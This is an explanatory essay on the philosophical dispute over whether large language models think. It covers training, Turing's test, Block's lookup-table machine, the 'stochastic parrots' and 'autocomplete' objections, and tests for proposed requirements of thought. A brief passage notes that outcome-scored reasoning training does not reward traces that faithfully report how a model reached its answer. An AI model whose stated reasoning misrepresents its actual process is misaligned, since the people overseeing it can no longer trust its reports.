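# Do large language models think? The dispute over what thinking requires

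## Language models and the argument from a missing property

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, and usually trained further to answer questions, follow instructions and solve problems. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on such models. They converse on almost any subject, write programs and solve hard mathematical problems, all of which takes thought when people do it. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers disagree about whether the models think. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) calls the two camps inflationists, who hold that at least some attributions of mentality to the models are accurate or appropriate, and deflationists, who deny this. Shanahan (2024) argues in *Talking about large language models* that the impression of a thinking creature at the other end is an illusion, because the systems are "fundamentally not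 like us". Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, find it increasingly hard to deny the models any mentality, partly because attributing beliefs and desires to them is so useful in predicting what they do.

Deflationists often argue that thinking requires a certain property, that language models lack it, and that the models therefore do not think. Judging such arguments requires knowing roughly what the models are and what "thinking" covers.

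### How a language model works

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a numerical weight. A language model handles text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Millière and Buckner (2026) write this probability as P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁) in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. After "To be or not to", a trained model will probably rank "be" highest. In training, an algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next in a real text. If the model gave that token probability *p*, its error is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. The algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this across trillions of words.

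Almost all current models use a design called the transformer, which turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from other tokens to a token's vector, in proportion to their relevance. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention lets the vector for "it" include information about "class". To write text, the system picks the next token from the network's final probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again. The pick is usually partly random, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, therefore distinguishes the whole distribution over possible continuations that a model has learned from any single sample of its output.

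This first stage, pretraining, yields a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then train it on examples of good answers. After that, people compare responses, and further training makes the kind they prefer more probable. Lin stresses that this later training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a filter on top of a neutral core. The weights stay fixed once training ends, so anything the system retains from a conversation is in the conversation's text or in separate storage that a product adds.

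Many recent models also write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they answer. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes the training method, in which the model generates a variable number of tokens before its final answer and only the final outcome gets a score. This works best for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, lists the requirements as hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power, and reports that habits such as self-verification appeared during training. This scoring favours traces that lead to right answers, without directly favouring those that correctly report how the model got there.

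People often sum this up by saying that a model "just" predicts the next word. Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to infer from that description that a model lacks sophisticated abilities. The inference overlooks later training and treats the goal that shaped a system as a full account of what the system does. Accurate prediction can also be demanding. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a text that begins "What is 347 × 28?" and goes on to a worked solution, which a model can continue correctly only if it has some procedure for multiplying. None of this shows that the models think, but anyone who argues that they don't think because they only predict words needs to say which property a predictor of words must lack.

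### Thinking, reasoning and inference

"Thinking" has no agreed scientific definition. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognition at the Santa Fe Institute, told the WBUR radio series *Brainwaves* that it is not really a scientific term and that its meaning has shifted, often in response to AI. In the 1950s and 1960s, many researchers believed that thinking was conscious, step-by-step logic, and they wrote programs that worked that way. The programs did poorly on real problems, and the idea of thinking as logic became less popular.

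Philosophers in this dispute mostly use a looser notion of thinking. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) says that thinking involves having thoughts and moving between them, and that thoughts include judgements as well as standing beliefs and desires. *Can Large Language Models Think?* (Chalmers, 2023) requires less, saying that a thinker can at least judge that something is the case.

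Inference is one kind of movement between thoughts. For example, someone may go from believing that it rained last night to believing that the ground is wet, and the first belief normally gives the second some support. Other movements involve no inference, as when the smell of sun cream reminds someone of a childhood holiday.

"Reasoning" is the most contested of these words. On demanding accounts, as Millière and Buckner describe them, a person reasons when she changes her beliefs or intentions in light of others that she holds as reasons, and she must recognise that those reasons support the change. More permissive accounts count a computation as reasoning, conscious or not, provided it applies general procedures instead of replaying memorised question-and-answer pairs. A system could easily meet the permissive standard without meeting the demanding one.

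To understand is to grasp what words mean or how something works. Lin distinguishes functional understanding, which a system shows by performing tasks reliably, from human-like understanding. Intelligence usually refers to how well a system copes with many sorts of problems, and some researchers ascribe it based on behaviour alone. A person can therefore call a model intelligent without deciding whether any thought underlies its performance.

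Engineers use several of these terms in their own ways. They call running a trained model "inference", whatever the model is doing, and they call models that write a reasoning trace "thinking models", as in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025). The training prompt in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) describes an assistant that "first thinks about the reasoning process in the mind" and places the result between special tags. This vocabulary doesn't settle whether the models think. As Gottlieb and colleagues remark, part of the question is whether the process engineers call inference is also inference in the philosopher's sense.

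### The form of the argument

With a letter in place of the property, the argument from a missing property runs:

1. Thinking requires P.
2. Large language models lack P.
3. So large language models do not think.

The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject one of its two premises. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend the view that models such as ChatGPT have a full range of mental states. They call the exchange a "Game of Lacks" and name the two replies "Needed, But Present" and "Not Needed".

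Memory is a simple example. The writer Cal Newport, whom Cappelen and Dever quote, observed that ChatGPT had no memory of past conversations. Someone might argue that thinking requires the ability to form lasting memories, that language models cannot form them, and that they therefore do not think. One reply denies the second premise. Some products store notes from earlier conversations and feed them back to the model, and perhaps that counts as memory. The other reply denies the first premise. People with severe amnesia, who can no longer form lasting memories of new events, still follow a conversation and work out answers to questions, so thinking is possible without that ability.

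A defender of the argument can answer both objections. She may say that stored notes are no more a memory than a diary is, and that the amnesic patient can still think with memories of earlier life. But each answer changes P slightly. The first makes it stricter, so that a notebook no longer qualifies. The second replaces the ability to form new memories with the possession of old ones, which a model's training might be said to supply. Such changes are common in these disputes. The argument works only if the same version of P makes both premises true, but a loose version is easier to find in a model, and a strict version is harder to defend as something every thinker needs.

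Cappelen and Dever also use a bolder form of "Needed, But Present", which starts from the conclusion that models think. Suppose detectives have a good case that Smith shot Jones, and a sceptic objects that the killer must have owned a gun and Smith did not. If the case against Smith is strong and the evidence that he owned no gun is weak, the sensible conclusion is that he did own one. Similarly, someone who is already confident that models think can accept that thinking requires P and infer that models have P. The argument depends on a strong prior case, so it will not persuade a reader who began with no opinion about whether models think. Good evidence that models lack P should also weaken the case that they think, just as a careful search that finds no gun should weaken the case against Smith.

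### Requirements, typical features and evidence

The word "requires" in the first premise can mean three different things. It can mean that the property is constitutive, so that nothing could count as the thing in question without it. A woman who has never married cannot be a widow, however much her life resembles a widow's. It can also mean that the property is typical. Most birds fly, but penguins are birds and do not. Finally, it can mean that the property is evidence. A lit window suggests that somebody is at home, but people sometimes sit in the dark, and timers switch on lamps in empty houses.

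The absence of a property P rules out thinking in every possible case only if P is a constitutive requirement. If P is merely typical of thinkers, its absence from a language model gives some reason to doubt that the model thinks. This reason is weaker the less the model resembles the thinkers from which we learned what is typical. If P is evidence of thinking, its absence may show only that we should look for other evidence. Test performance is one such kind of evidence, and Millière and Buckner treat it as a defeasible sign of an underlying competence, meaning that further facts can overturn it. Chalmers gives the same status to Alan Turing's proposal that a machine thinks if its conversation is indistinguishable from a person's.

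Authors do not always make clear which claim they intend. In *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, Stoljar and Zhang (2024) argue from the premise that thinkers are "by their nature rational", which sounds constitutive. But they also say, as Gottlieb and colleagues report, that the premise is not a necessary truth and holds only by and large. This does not make the argument invalid, since a premise can be true without being necessary, but it changes what support the premise needs. If we learned of the link between thinking and rationality from the thinkers we know, someone must still show that it extends to a system built and trained so differently.

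### What is supposed to think

"ChatGPT" can refer to several things, and one may have a property that another lacks. The first candidate is the trained network, the fixed set of weights. Beckmann and Butlin list Chalmers's reasons against it: the network in this sense is an abstract mathematical function, it does not change during a conversation, and it produces very different behaviour in different settings. A particular piece of hardware is also a poor candidate, because different data centres may process a user's first and second messages, and a single chip serves many users at once.

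A third candidate is the instance, meaning the model as it runs in one conversation, wherever the computing takes place. Chalmers takes a similar view in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, where he holds that we talk to virtual entities tied to threads of conversation. The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that only the transcript carries over from one step of a conversation to the next, and that this is too little to make the lasting conversation partner more than an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention carries over far more. In the model Llama 3 70B, the computation at the 101st token draws on 64,000 separate links to stored results from earlier tokens (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, times 100 earlier positions). But another machine with the same weights could recompute those results from the transcript, which makes the figure weaker evidence than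 it seems.

The last candidate is the character. Marks and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, compare the network to an author and the helpful Assistant to a person in the author's story. They think it makes sense to speak of the Assistant's beliefs and goals even where it is doubtful that the network has any. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, go further. They argue that it is plausible that such characters have minds, because we cannot efficiently predict how a conversation will go without attributing mental states to them. Birch, by contrast, holds that users project these characters onto the text.

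Whether the second premise is true can depend on whether "the model" means the network, the instance or the character. The network's weights don't change during a conversation, so the network learns nothing from it, but the instance still has access to what the user wrote ten minutes ago. If someone shows that the network lacks P and concludes that the character does not think, the premise and the conclusion are about different things. Many writers don't specify which they mean. Gottlieb and colleagues mostly speak of the underlying model and say they hope the choice makes no difference.

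### The properties in dispute

Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several candidates for P, some of them long before language models existed:

- Rationality: Stoljar and Zhang argue that ChatGPT, if it thought at all, would fail to respond correctly to its evidence, and that a thinker does not fail in that way.
- Inference for reasons: Paul Boghossian holds that a person who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion.
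- Structured representations: Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that thought needs representations built up from parts, as sentences are, and that neural networks either lack them or merely implement an older kind of symbolic machine.
- A model of the world: Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues gave sceptics the phrase "stochastic parrots", for systems that stitch together linguistic forms without reference to what they mean.
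- Senses and contact with things: Stevan Harnad argued in 1990 that symbols get their meaning through capacities to perceive and act, and Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that nobody could learn meaning from the form of text alone.
- Consciousness: John Searle held that a state is mental only if it is conscious or could become so.
- Meaning of one's own: Searle also held that the symbols in a computer mean only what people take them to mean.
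- Goals: Chalmers counted the lack of stable goals and unified agency among the possible grounds for denying that the models of 2023 could think.
- Reliable reasoning: Shojaee and colleagues, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reads them, inferred from failures on enlarged logic puzzles that "reasoning" models do not think.
- Faithful reasoning traces: Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues deny that the steps a model writes down are reliable evidence of reasoning, since a trace can be invalid and the answer still correct.

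## Turing's test and the machine that looks up its answers

Someone who only talks to a machine can't observe many of the properties on this list. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by its conversation, which would be simpler than examining its inside. Many philosophers think they have to look inside, and a main reason is an imaginary machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in 1981.

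### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) starts with the question "Can machines think?" but soon replaces it with a game. He argues that if the meaning of "think" depended on common usage, an opinion poll could answer the question, which he considers absurd. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then gives the man's part to a machine and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. In the version now called the Turing test, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a person.

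Turing admits that the game may be unfair to machines, since a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. He replies that we need not worry about this if a machine can play the game well. In effect, he treats success in the game as sufficient for thinking but not necessary.

He also considers the suspicion that a machine might only repeat what someone had put into it. Examiners already question students aloud to find out whether they understand a subject or have learnt it "parrot fashion". Turing imagines a machine that has written a sonnet comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubts that anyone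 would dismiss such answers as an easy trick if the machine could keep them up.

Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, report that OpenAI's GPT-4 passed for human at least 30 per cent of the time in a two-person version of the test. In 2026 they wrote that models reliably pass short, controlled tests. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, presents the resulting puzzle as three claims that cannot all be true: whatever passes the test can think, current language models pass it, and current language models do not think. Anyone who accepts the last two claims must hold that something can pass without thinking. The standard argument for this is based on Block's machine.

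### Block's machine

Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, begins by improving the test. Human judges are easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore removes the judge. On the improved proposal, intelligence is the capacity to give a sensible sequence of replies to any sequence of remarks, whatever they may be. By "intelligence" he means the possession of thought or reason, which a slow-witted person has as much as a clever one. His argument against the proposal runs:

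1. If intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any remarks, then anything with that capacity is intelligent.
2. A machine could have that capacity by looking up stored replies.
3. Such a machine would not be intelligent.
4. So intelligence is not the capacity to reply sensibly to any remarks.

Premise 1 only spells out the proposal. Block supports premise 2 by pointing out that people can type only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour. Suppose that a large team of programmers lists every string that reads as a conversation in which at least one side makes sense. They might write that side's replies as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth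 sentence of one of them. A longer test would need a longer list, but the machine would work the same way.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Block says that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any wit in its replies is the programmers' own. Someone might object that this is true of every machine, since people build them all. Block answers that giving a machine general ways to learn and solve problems is different from writing its jokes for it. If his machine makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun for that conversation. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so his brilliant-looking games are no evidence that he is brilliant.

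Block holds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if its list had come about by cosmic accident instead of being written by programmers, because what it does with the list would be just as elementary. A reader who thinks that good conversation simply is thinking can still reject premise 3 and accept that the machine thinks, but few philosophers do. Millière and Buckner report a consensus that the machine, nicknamed "Blockhead", would not count as intelligent.

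### The size of the table

The list would be enormous. Take a vocabulary of 20,000 words and conversations of only 100 words, which is less than a minute of speech. Each of the 100 places can hold any of the 20,000 words, so the number of possible strings is

20,000¹⁰⁰ = 2¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴³⁰.

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. With one string stored on every atom, the machine would still hold only one string in 10³⁵⁰.

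Most of those strings are nonsense, but the meaningful ones are still too many to store. Block supposes, arbitrarily as he says, that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's test takes about 100 sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. If the machine stored only one reply to each thing the interrogator might say, only the interrogator's 50 sentences could vary, and the number would fall to 10⁷⁵⁰. Block also suggests limiting the test to Basic English, a simplified form of the language with 850 words, but even this allows about 10²⁹³ strings of 100 words. With the full 20,000 words, strings of just 19 words outnumber the atoms in the observable universe.

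The computer scientist Stuart Shieber calculated the physical limit more carefully in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), taking into account the age of the universe and the time that signals need to travel. He reports in his blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) that a machine that only retrieves memorised replies could pass a test lasting no more than a few seconds.

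Block foresaw this difficulty and thinks it doesn't undermine his argument. A definition of intelligence has to hold in every possible case, so a single logically possible exception refutes it, whether or not anyone could build the exception. He adds that a smaller machine, combining some stored conversations with tricks like Weizenbaum's, might do as well as most people, who get bored and stop listening. But McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, insists that the table must be exhaustive and must not rely on vaguely imagined tricks. This seems right. Weizenbaum's own tricks rarely fooled anyone for long, and if better ones could keep up an hour's conversation, a machine using them would no longer be obviously unintelligent.

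The physical limit on lookup matters if we treat the test as evidence of thought rather than a definition of it. If pure lookup fails within seconds, a machine that converses well for an hour must be working out at least some of its replies. Passing a long test is therefore good evidence of more than retrieval, though it doesn't guarantee thought.

### What the example leaves open

Block's example rules out only one way of producing conversation, and it does not identify the inner property that thinking needs. Block says his machine lacks a certain "richness" of information processing, perhaps to do with general principles of learning and problem solving, and that he wishes he could say more. He also does not require a thinker to work as people do. He imagines that we meet Martians, trade with them and enjoy their films, and that psychologists then find mechanisms in their heads very different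 from ours. He thinks calling them unintelligent for that reason would be crude chauvinism.

Daniel Dennett suggested a small change to the behavioural definition: a system would count as intelligent if it replies sensibly and avoids an exponential explosion, in which each further step of a task multiplies the resources needed. This excludes the table. Block responds that the change concedes his point, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the system. It may also be the wrong condition. Human minds may only postpone the explosion for as long as they need to, in which case requiring systems to avoid it altogether would count people as unintelligent.

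Block also describes a computer that avoids the explosion and, in his view, still doesn't think. It works out what you would say by calculating the paths of all the particles in your body. When you talk philosophy, it calculates trajectories and produces the same words. Block calls this device only "arguably" unintelligent, and it is a much weaker example than the table. The calculation tracks every change in your brain that leads to your words, and many people would say that such a simulation thinks. Intuitions are firm about plain retrieval but much less so about anything more complicated, so it matters how far language models rely on retrieval.

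### How much language models look up

Millière and Buckner propose treating the claim that language models are Blockheads as a null hypothesis, to hold until the evidence refutes it. Animal psychologists similarly try to explain a clever performance by reflex or simple conditioning before they credit the animal with insight.

Some evidence supports the hypothesis. Neural networks can learn the labels of millions of examples even when researchers have assigned those labels at random, which is possible only by memorising them. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, the *New York Times* documented models reproducing long passages of its articles word for word. A model's training data may also include an exam's questions, in which case good marks are little evidence that it can work out the answers itself.

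But a model is too small to store all the text it was trained on. Meta trained the largest version of its Llama 2 model, which has 70 billion weights, on 2 trillion tokens, or about 29 tokens per weight. A weight usually takes up 16 bits, so the weights could not hold an exact record of the text even if each token needed only one bit. The model can store some passages verbatim, but it has to capture the rest through more general regularities. Millière and Buckner cite research by Morris and colleagues (2025) showing that models' capacity to memorise is limited.

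The training text is also far too short to serve as Block's table. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 8 trillion three-word strings, four times the number of tokens in Llama 2's training text. Most of these strings make no sense, but the number of sensible ones also grows very fast with length, so a conversation of a few hundred words will almost never match one that the model has read. Millière and Buckner conclude that language models are not literally Blockheads, citing a study by Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) as evidence that models produce text found nowhere in their training data.

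New wording is a low standard, since a program that shuffles words at random also meets it. More sophisticated sceptics grant that the outputs are new and sensible, but hold that models succeed only on tasks close to their training examples. Statisticians call this interpolation, as opposed to extrapolation to unfamiliar cases. These sceptics cite tests in which a small change of phrasing ruins a model's performance. But they accept that models generalise and dispute only how far. Recombining old patterns also doesn't clearly set models apart from people. Millière and Buckner point to a tradition going back to David Hume, in which flexible copying of patterns from experience could be the basis of intelligence and even creativity.

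### Parrots and autocomplete

Other critics argue from how a model produces its text. Bender, Gebru and colleagues argue that the models are stochastic parrots because they combine words by probability, "without any reference to meaning". Rapaport replies that, at the same level of description, a human brain is a system for firing neurons. Nearly everyone accepts that firing neurons can yield meaning, so he asks whether stochastic parroting could yield it too. His comparison doesn't show that it does. But everyone accepts that the models combine sequences of words by probability, and this doesn't rule out meaning. "Without any reference to meaning" is the conclusion the critics need to prove.

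A more popular version calls the models "just autocomplete". Cappelen and Dever quote the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who describes them as "little more than autocomplete on steroids", and the AI researcher Michael Wooldridge, who compares them to text completion on a mobile phone. Cappelen and Dever call this the "just an X" fallacy. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player, and a van Gogh is pigment in oil but also a great painting. The redescription fallacy is a special case in which X is predicting tokens. Turing had already noticed the attitude behind such remarks. He wrote that people are rarely impressed when someone explains how a machine could do something that supposedly only humans can do, because any mechanical method strikes them as "really rather base".

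Facts about a model's design can still support sceptical conclusions. Millière and Buckner mention proofs from complexity theory that transformers with certain resources cannot solve certain problems. People who say "just autocomplete" rarely try to derive a model's failure at a specific task from its design, as these proofs do.

### Explanations without reasoning

In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) make a more detailed case about abduction, which is inference from evidence to an explanation. For example, a woman comes home to a wet lawn and concludes that it has rained. She may be wrong, since a sprinkler could also have wet the lawn.

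Floridi and colleagues argue that language models only appear to reason in this way. Asked why a car won't start on a cold morning, a model may mention a weak battery and thickened engine oil, then pick the battery as the likelier cause. A mechanic might say the same after weighing the possibilities, but they say the model is producing sentences that are likely to follow such a question, because people have written so many explanations of car trouble. Similarly, a model predicts the word "fire", whereas a person who sees smoke infers a real fire. Floridi and colleagues add that models do not check their hypotheses against the world, and often guess when they should ask for more information.

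Parts of this case have little to do with inference. Someone who reads about smoke in a letter can infer a fire without seeing either, so the smoke example is about how words connect with things. The lack of checking doesn't rule out inference either. A mechanic who suggests over the telephone that the battery is at fault has inferred an explanation before anyone opens the bonnet. Floridi and colleagues themselves distinguish proposing a hypothesis from testing it.

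Floridi and colleagues mainly claim that a model repeats familiar explanations and doesn't work them out. This could be tested by telling the model that the car's headlights are bright and the engine turns over briskly. The battery is then a poor explanation, but a system that could only repeat the most common answer would still give it. Floridi and colleagues expect models to fail when a problem has an unfamiliar twist, and they cite analogy puzzles that models failed after slight changes. Where models do better than people, they suggest that training supplied many similar examples. That may well be true of a standard exam, but it could hardly explain a correct solution to a problem that nobody had solved before. And if every failure is taken to show a lack of reasoning and every success to show familiarity, no result could count against the claim. Its defenders need to say in advance how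 unfamiliar a problem must be for a correct solution to count as evidence of reasoning.

### If prediction explains everything

Someone who says "just autocomplete" can repair the argument by adding the premise that prediction fully explains everything the model does, which leaves nothing for thought to explain. Cappelen and Dever reply that nobody knows how to give such an explanation, for language models or for the human brain. They also argue that if "everything the model does" includes understanding questions and changing its mind, the sceptic has admitted that the model does these things, and if it doesn't include them, the sceptic has assumed that the model lacks the abilities in dispute.

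The dilemma overlooks that a sceptic can describe the behaviour without assuming anything about understanding, as the production of certain strings of text after others. She can then argue that we don't need thought to explain the strings, just as we don't need Zeus to explain lightning.

Alex Grzankowski and colleagues answer this version in *Deflating Deflationism*. They say the argument works only if the two explanations compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and the explanation without thought is the better one. Electrical discharge and Zeus are competing explanations of lightning. It is less clear that prediction competes with reasoning, because a system might predict the last word of a logical argument by working out what follows, as in the earlier multiplication example. In people, an explanation in terms of neurons doesn't usually displace one in terms of beliefs.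 A sceptic who thinks a mechanical explanation does displace beliefs in language models must either accept the same conclusion about people or explain the difference.

Explaining a model's output as token prediction has the advantage of simplicity, since it adds no mental states. But this explanation fits any output, so it gives no idea which tasks a model will manage. If we suppose instead that a model can work out what other people believe, we should expect it to cope with new stories about characters who hold false beliefs, and tests could prove us wrong. A sceptic may answer that if models only predict tokens, we should expect them to fail when someone slightly changes a familiar task. Grzankowski and colleagues respond that this forecast comes from a further hypothesis, that the model matches superficial patterns. A model could predict tokens by matching such patterns or by using a general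 ability, and we can only find out which by testing it.

They grant that the sceptic's argument works in some cases. If a model reports that it has feelings, its training on countless human reports of feelings plausibly explains the output without appeal to actual feelings. An imitated report of pain can sound as good as a sincere one, but copying old answers will not solve new sums. The argument is therefore strongest where a system could produce the output equally well without the capacity in question.

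Other arguments appeal to how a model was produced to try to show that thought could not explain its output. Bender and colleagues argue that a language model's text reflects neither communicative intent nor any representation of the reader's mind, because its training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a system may learn to represent people's intentions by predicting what they write, and that later training on people's preferences makes this especially plausible. Even if models lack such representations, a further argument is needed to show that understanding requires them. The claim that a model cannot feel pain because it has no body also needs further argument, since researchers disagree about whether consciousness requires a body.

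## What could justify a requirement for thought, and when it is too narrow

A claim that thinking requires some property P, such as having a body, needs support. That support could come from how people ordinarily use the word "think", from imagined cases, from scientific theories of how people think, or from how P helps explain what thinkers can do.

### Where a requirement could get its support

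Ordinary usage is enough to establish some requirements. A widow must have been married, for example, because competent speakers won't call anyone else a widow. But speakers do use mental words for language models, and Cappelen and Dever offer a test of whether they mean it. If a woman says her refrigerator is angry with her and a friend asks whether refrigerators can get angry, she takes it back and explains that the ice machine keeps turning off. If she says ChatGPT told her how to get from Heathrow to central London and the friend asks whether ChatGPT really tells people things, she will probably say yes and describe the directions. Her standing by the remark doesn't make it true, but it does make it hard to argue that the meaning of these words excludes machines.

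Science can also correct everyday usage. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski and colleagues give the example of "plant". Biologists have taught us that kelp is not a plant, but everyday usage still helps determine which natural group the word refers to. It refers to all green plants, because a narrower group would leave out much of what people had been calling plants. Grzankowski and colleagues think ordinary talk of beliefs and desires in language models should guide theories of the mind in the same way. Such talk is evidence, but a good theory may overrule it if it can explain why people were wrong.

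An imagined case can refute a definition, as Block's lookup-table machine did, but establishing a requirement with one is much harder. The table lacks a body, feelings and goals as well as general methods of solving problems, so we can't learn which absence matters just by judging that it doesn't think. Cappelen and Dever add that a possible exception doesn't weaken evidence about an actual case. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we conclude that he is the murderer, even though an innocent man could conceivably be in the same position. To use the table against language models, a sceptic has to name the feature whose absence explains why the table doesn't think, and then show that language models lack it too.

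A scientific theory of human thinking describes how people think, but whether it also reveals what thinking is depends on whether thinking is more like gold or like walking. Chemists discovered that gold is the element with 79 protons. Pyrite looks like gold but isn't, because we sort metals by what they are made of. People walk with muscles and tendons, but Cappelen and Dever point out that watching a humanoid robot is enough to see that walking doesn't require them. If thinking is like gold, a theory of the human mind could uncover a real requirement that we couldn't have guessed from the word. If it is like walking, the theory describes one way of thinking among possibly many. Research on people alone can't settle whether thinking is like gold or like walking.

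The remaining way to support a requirement is to show that something thinkers can do depends on it. If nothing could multiply any two numbers it was given without a procedure for multiplying, then machines would need such a procedure for that ability as much as people do. Requirements of this kind don't depend on human biology, so they apply to machines more easily than the others. But they are an awkward basis for denying that a machine thinks, because a model that has the ability either meets the supposed requirement or is a counterexample to it. The argument can succeed only against a system that lacks the ability.

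### Tests for a proposed requirement

A proposed requirement for thought is probably too narrow if a known thinker doesn't meet it. One proposal is that a thinker must be able to put its thoughts into words. Infants can't do this, and neither can crows, which make tools to get food. Another is that a thinker must be aware of its thinking while it happens. But the mathematician Henri Poincaré reported that the key to a problem he had put aside came to him as he stepped onto an omnibus, apparently after mental work he was unaware of. A defender of these requirements can reply that neither case involves thinking, because the crow only has a practical skill and Poincaré's brain was merely active. The defender then needs a reason for drawing the line there, other than that it excludes language models.

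Cappelen and Dever turn this test into a rule, the "Anti-Discrimination Response": before objecting to the claim that a machine has a mental life, check whether the objection would also count against some human being. They apply it to Shanahan's claim that people's mutual understanding and trust rest on a shared "form of life", which is absent with a language model. They answer that some people live apart from everyone else, or trust nobody, and still think. This answer is weaker than it looks, because a hermit grew up among other people and learned to talk from them. His case shows that thought can continue without a shared life, but not that it could begin without one. Comparing humans and animals also can't show whether thought requires something that every known thinker has, such as living cells.

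For such properties, we have to ask whether we can conceive of a thinker without them. Readers of science fiction can easily conceive of thinkers made of something quite unlike human tissue. But conceivability is a fallible guide to what is possible. Someone in 1700 could easily have conceived of water without hydrogen, even though all water contains it. An imagined alien is therefore strong evidence against a requirement said to follow from the meaning of the word "think", but only weak evidence against one that a scientist claims to have discovered.

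Some requirements for thought merely demand that a thinker resemble us. We can identify them by asking what the required property contributes. Someone who claims that a thinker must have neurons, for example, needs to explain what neurons do for thought. Perhaps they combine many signals and change with experience. We can then ask whether something else could do the same. If the defender insists that only neurons will serve, but can't name anything that the substitute leaves out, she is asking for resemblance to people.

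### Chauvinism and liberalism

In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block called a theory of mind chauvinist if it denies mental states to things that have them, and liberal if it grants them to things that don't. We can check whether a definition of thinking is too narrow, and so chauvinist, by applying it to infants, crows and aliens. To check whether it is too wide, and so liberal, we can apply it to simple devices that almost nobody believes can think.

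If a thinker is anything that registers the state of its surroundings and acts to bring them closer to a goal, then a thermostat thinks. When it is set to 20 degrees, it registers that the room is at 17 and switches on the heating. The computer scientist John McCarthy accepted something close to this in 1979, when he ascribed to thermostats beliefs such as that the room is too cold. Most people would rather reject the definition than accept that thermostats think. If a thinker is instead anything that solves problems by general procedures and not from memorised answers, then a pocket calculator thinks, because it can multiply two numbers that nobody has multiplied before. People who hold the most permissive accounts of reasoning must therefore accept that calculators reason or add a further requirement.

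It is hard to add a requirement that excludes the calculator without also excluding things that do think. If we require that a thinker can explain its steps, we exclude infants and crows too. If we require a wide range of abilities, we have to say how wide, and a person left with very few abilities after an injury may still think. Grzankowski and colleagues describe the same difficulty for belief. People usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts something they believe, and on a very detailed account of belief, this discomfort is part of what belief is. A creature that changed its mind calmly would then have no beliefs. On Dennett's much looser account, a chess computer might qualify as a true believer. To find the right level of detail, we need to know which features make a state a belief and which merely accompany belief in humans. Studying people won't easily tell us, because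 in people the features occur together.

### The Game of Lacks

Cappelen and Dever devote a chapter, "The Game of Lacks", to arguments that language models can't do something because they lack a certain property. The two replies are that the property isn't needed and that the models have it. One of their examples is Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn's argument that language models can't make assertions. Butlin and Viebahn hold that whoever asserts something must be open to sanction for getting it wrong. They argue that a sanction has to be bad for the one who receives it, and that nothing is bad for a language model because it has no interests.

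A defender who replies "Not Needed" can't just deny the requirement, so she should look for a known counterexample. If the requirement is that assertion must be open to sanction, a dying man who names his killer might be one, since nobody could punish him for lying. A defender who replies "Needed, But Present" may find the property in an unfamiliar form. If thought requires perception, for example, Cappelen and Dever suggest that a model may perceive the text that users type. Electrical signals carry the text to the model, much as they carry information from the retina to the visual cortex. This reply faces the problem of liberalism, because signals also travel from a calculator's keys to its chip, so the defender has to say what perception involves besides receiving signals.

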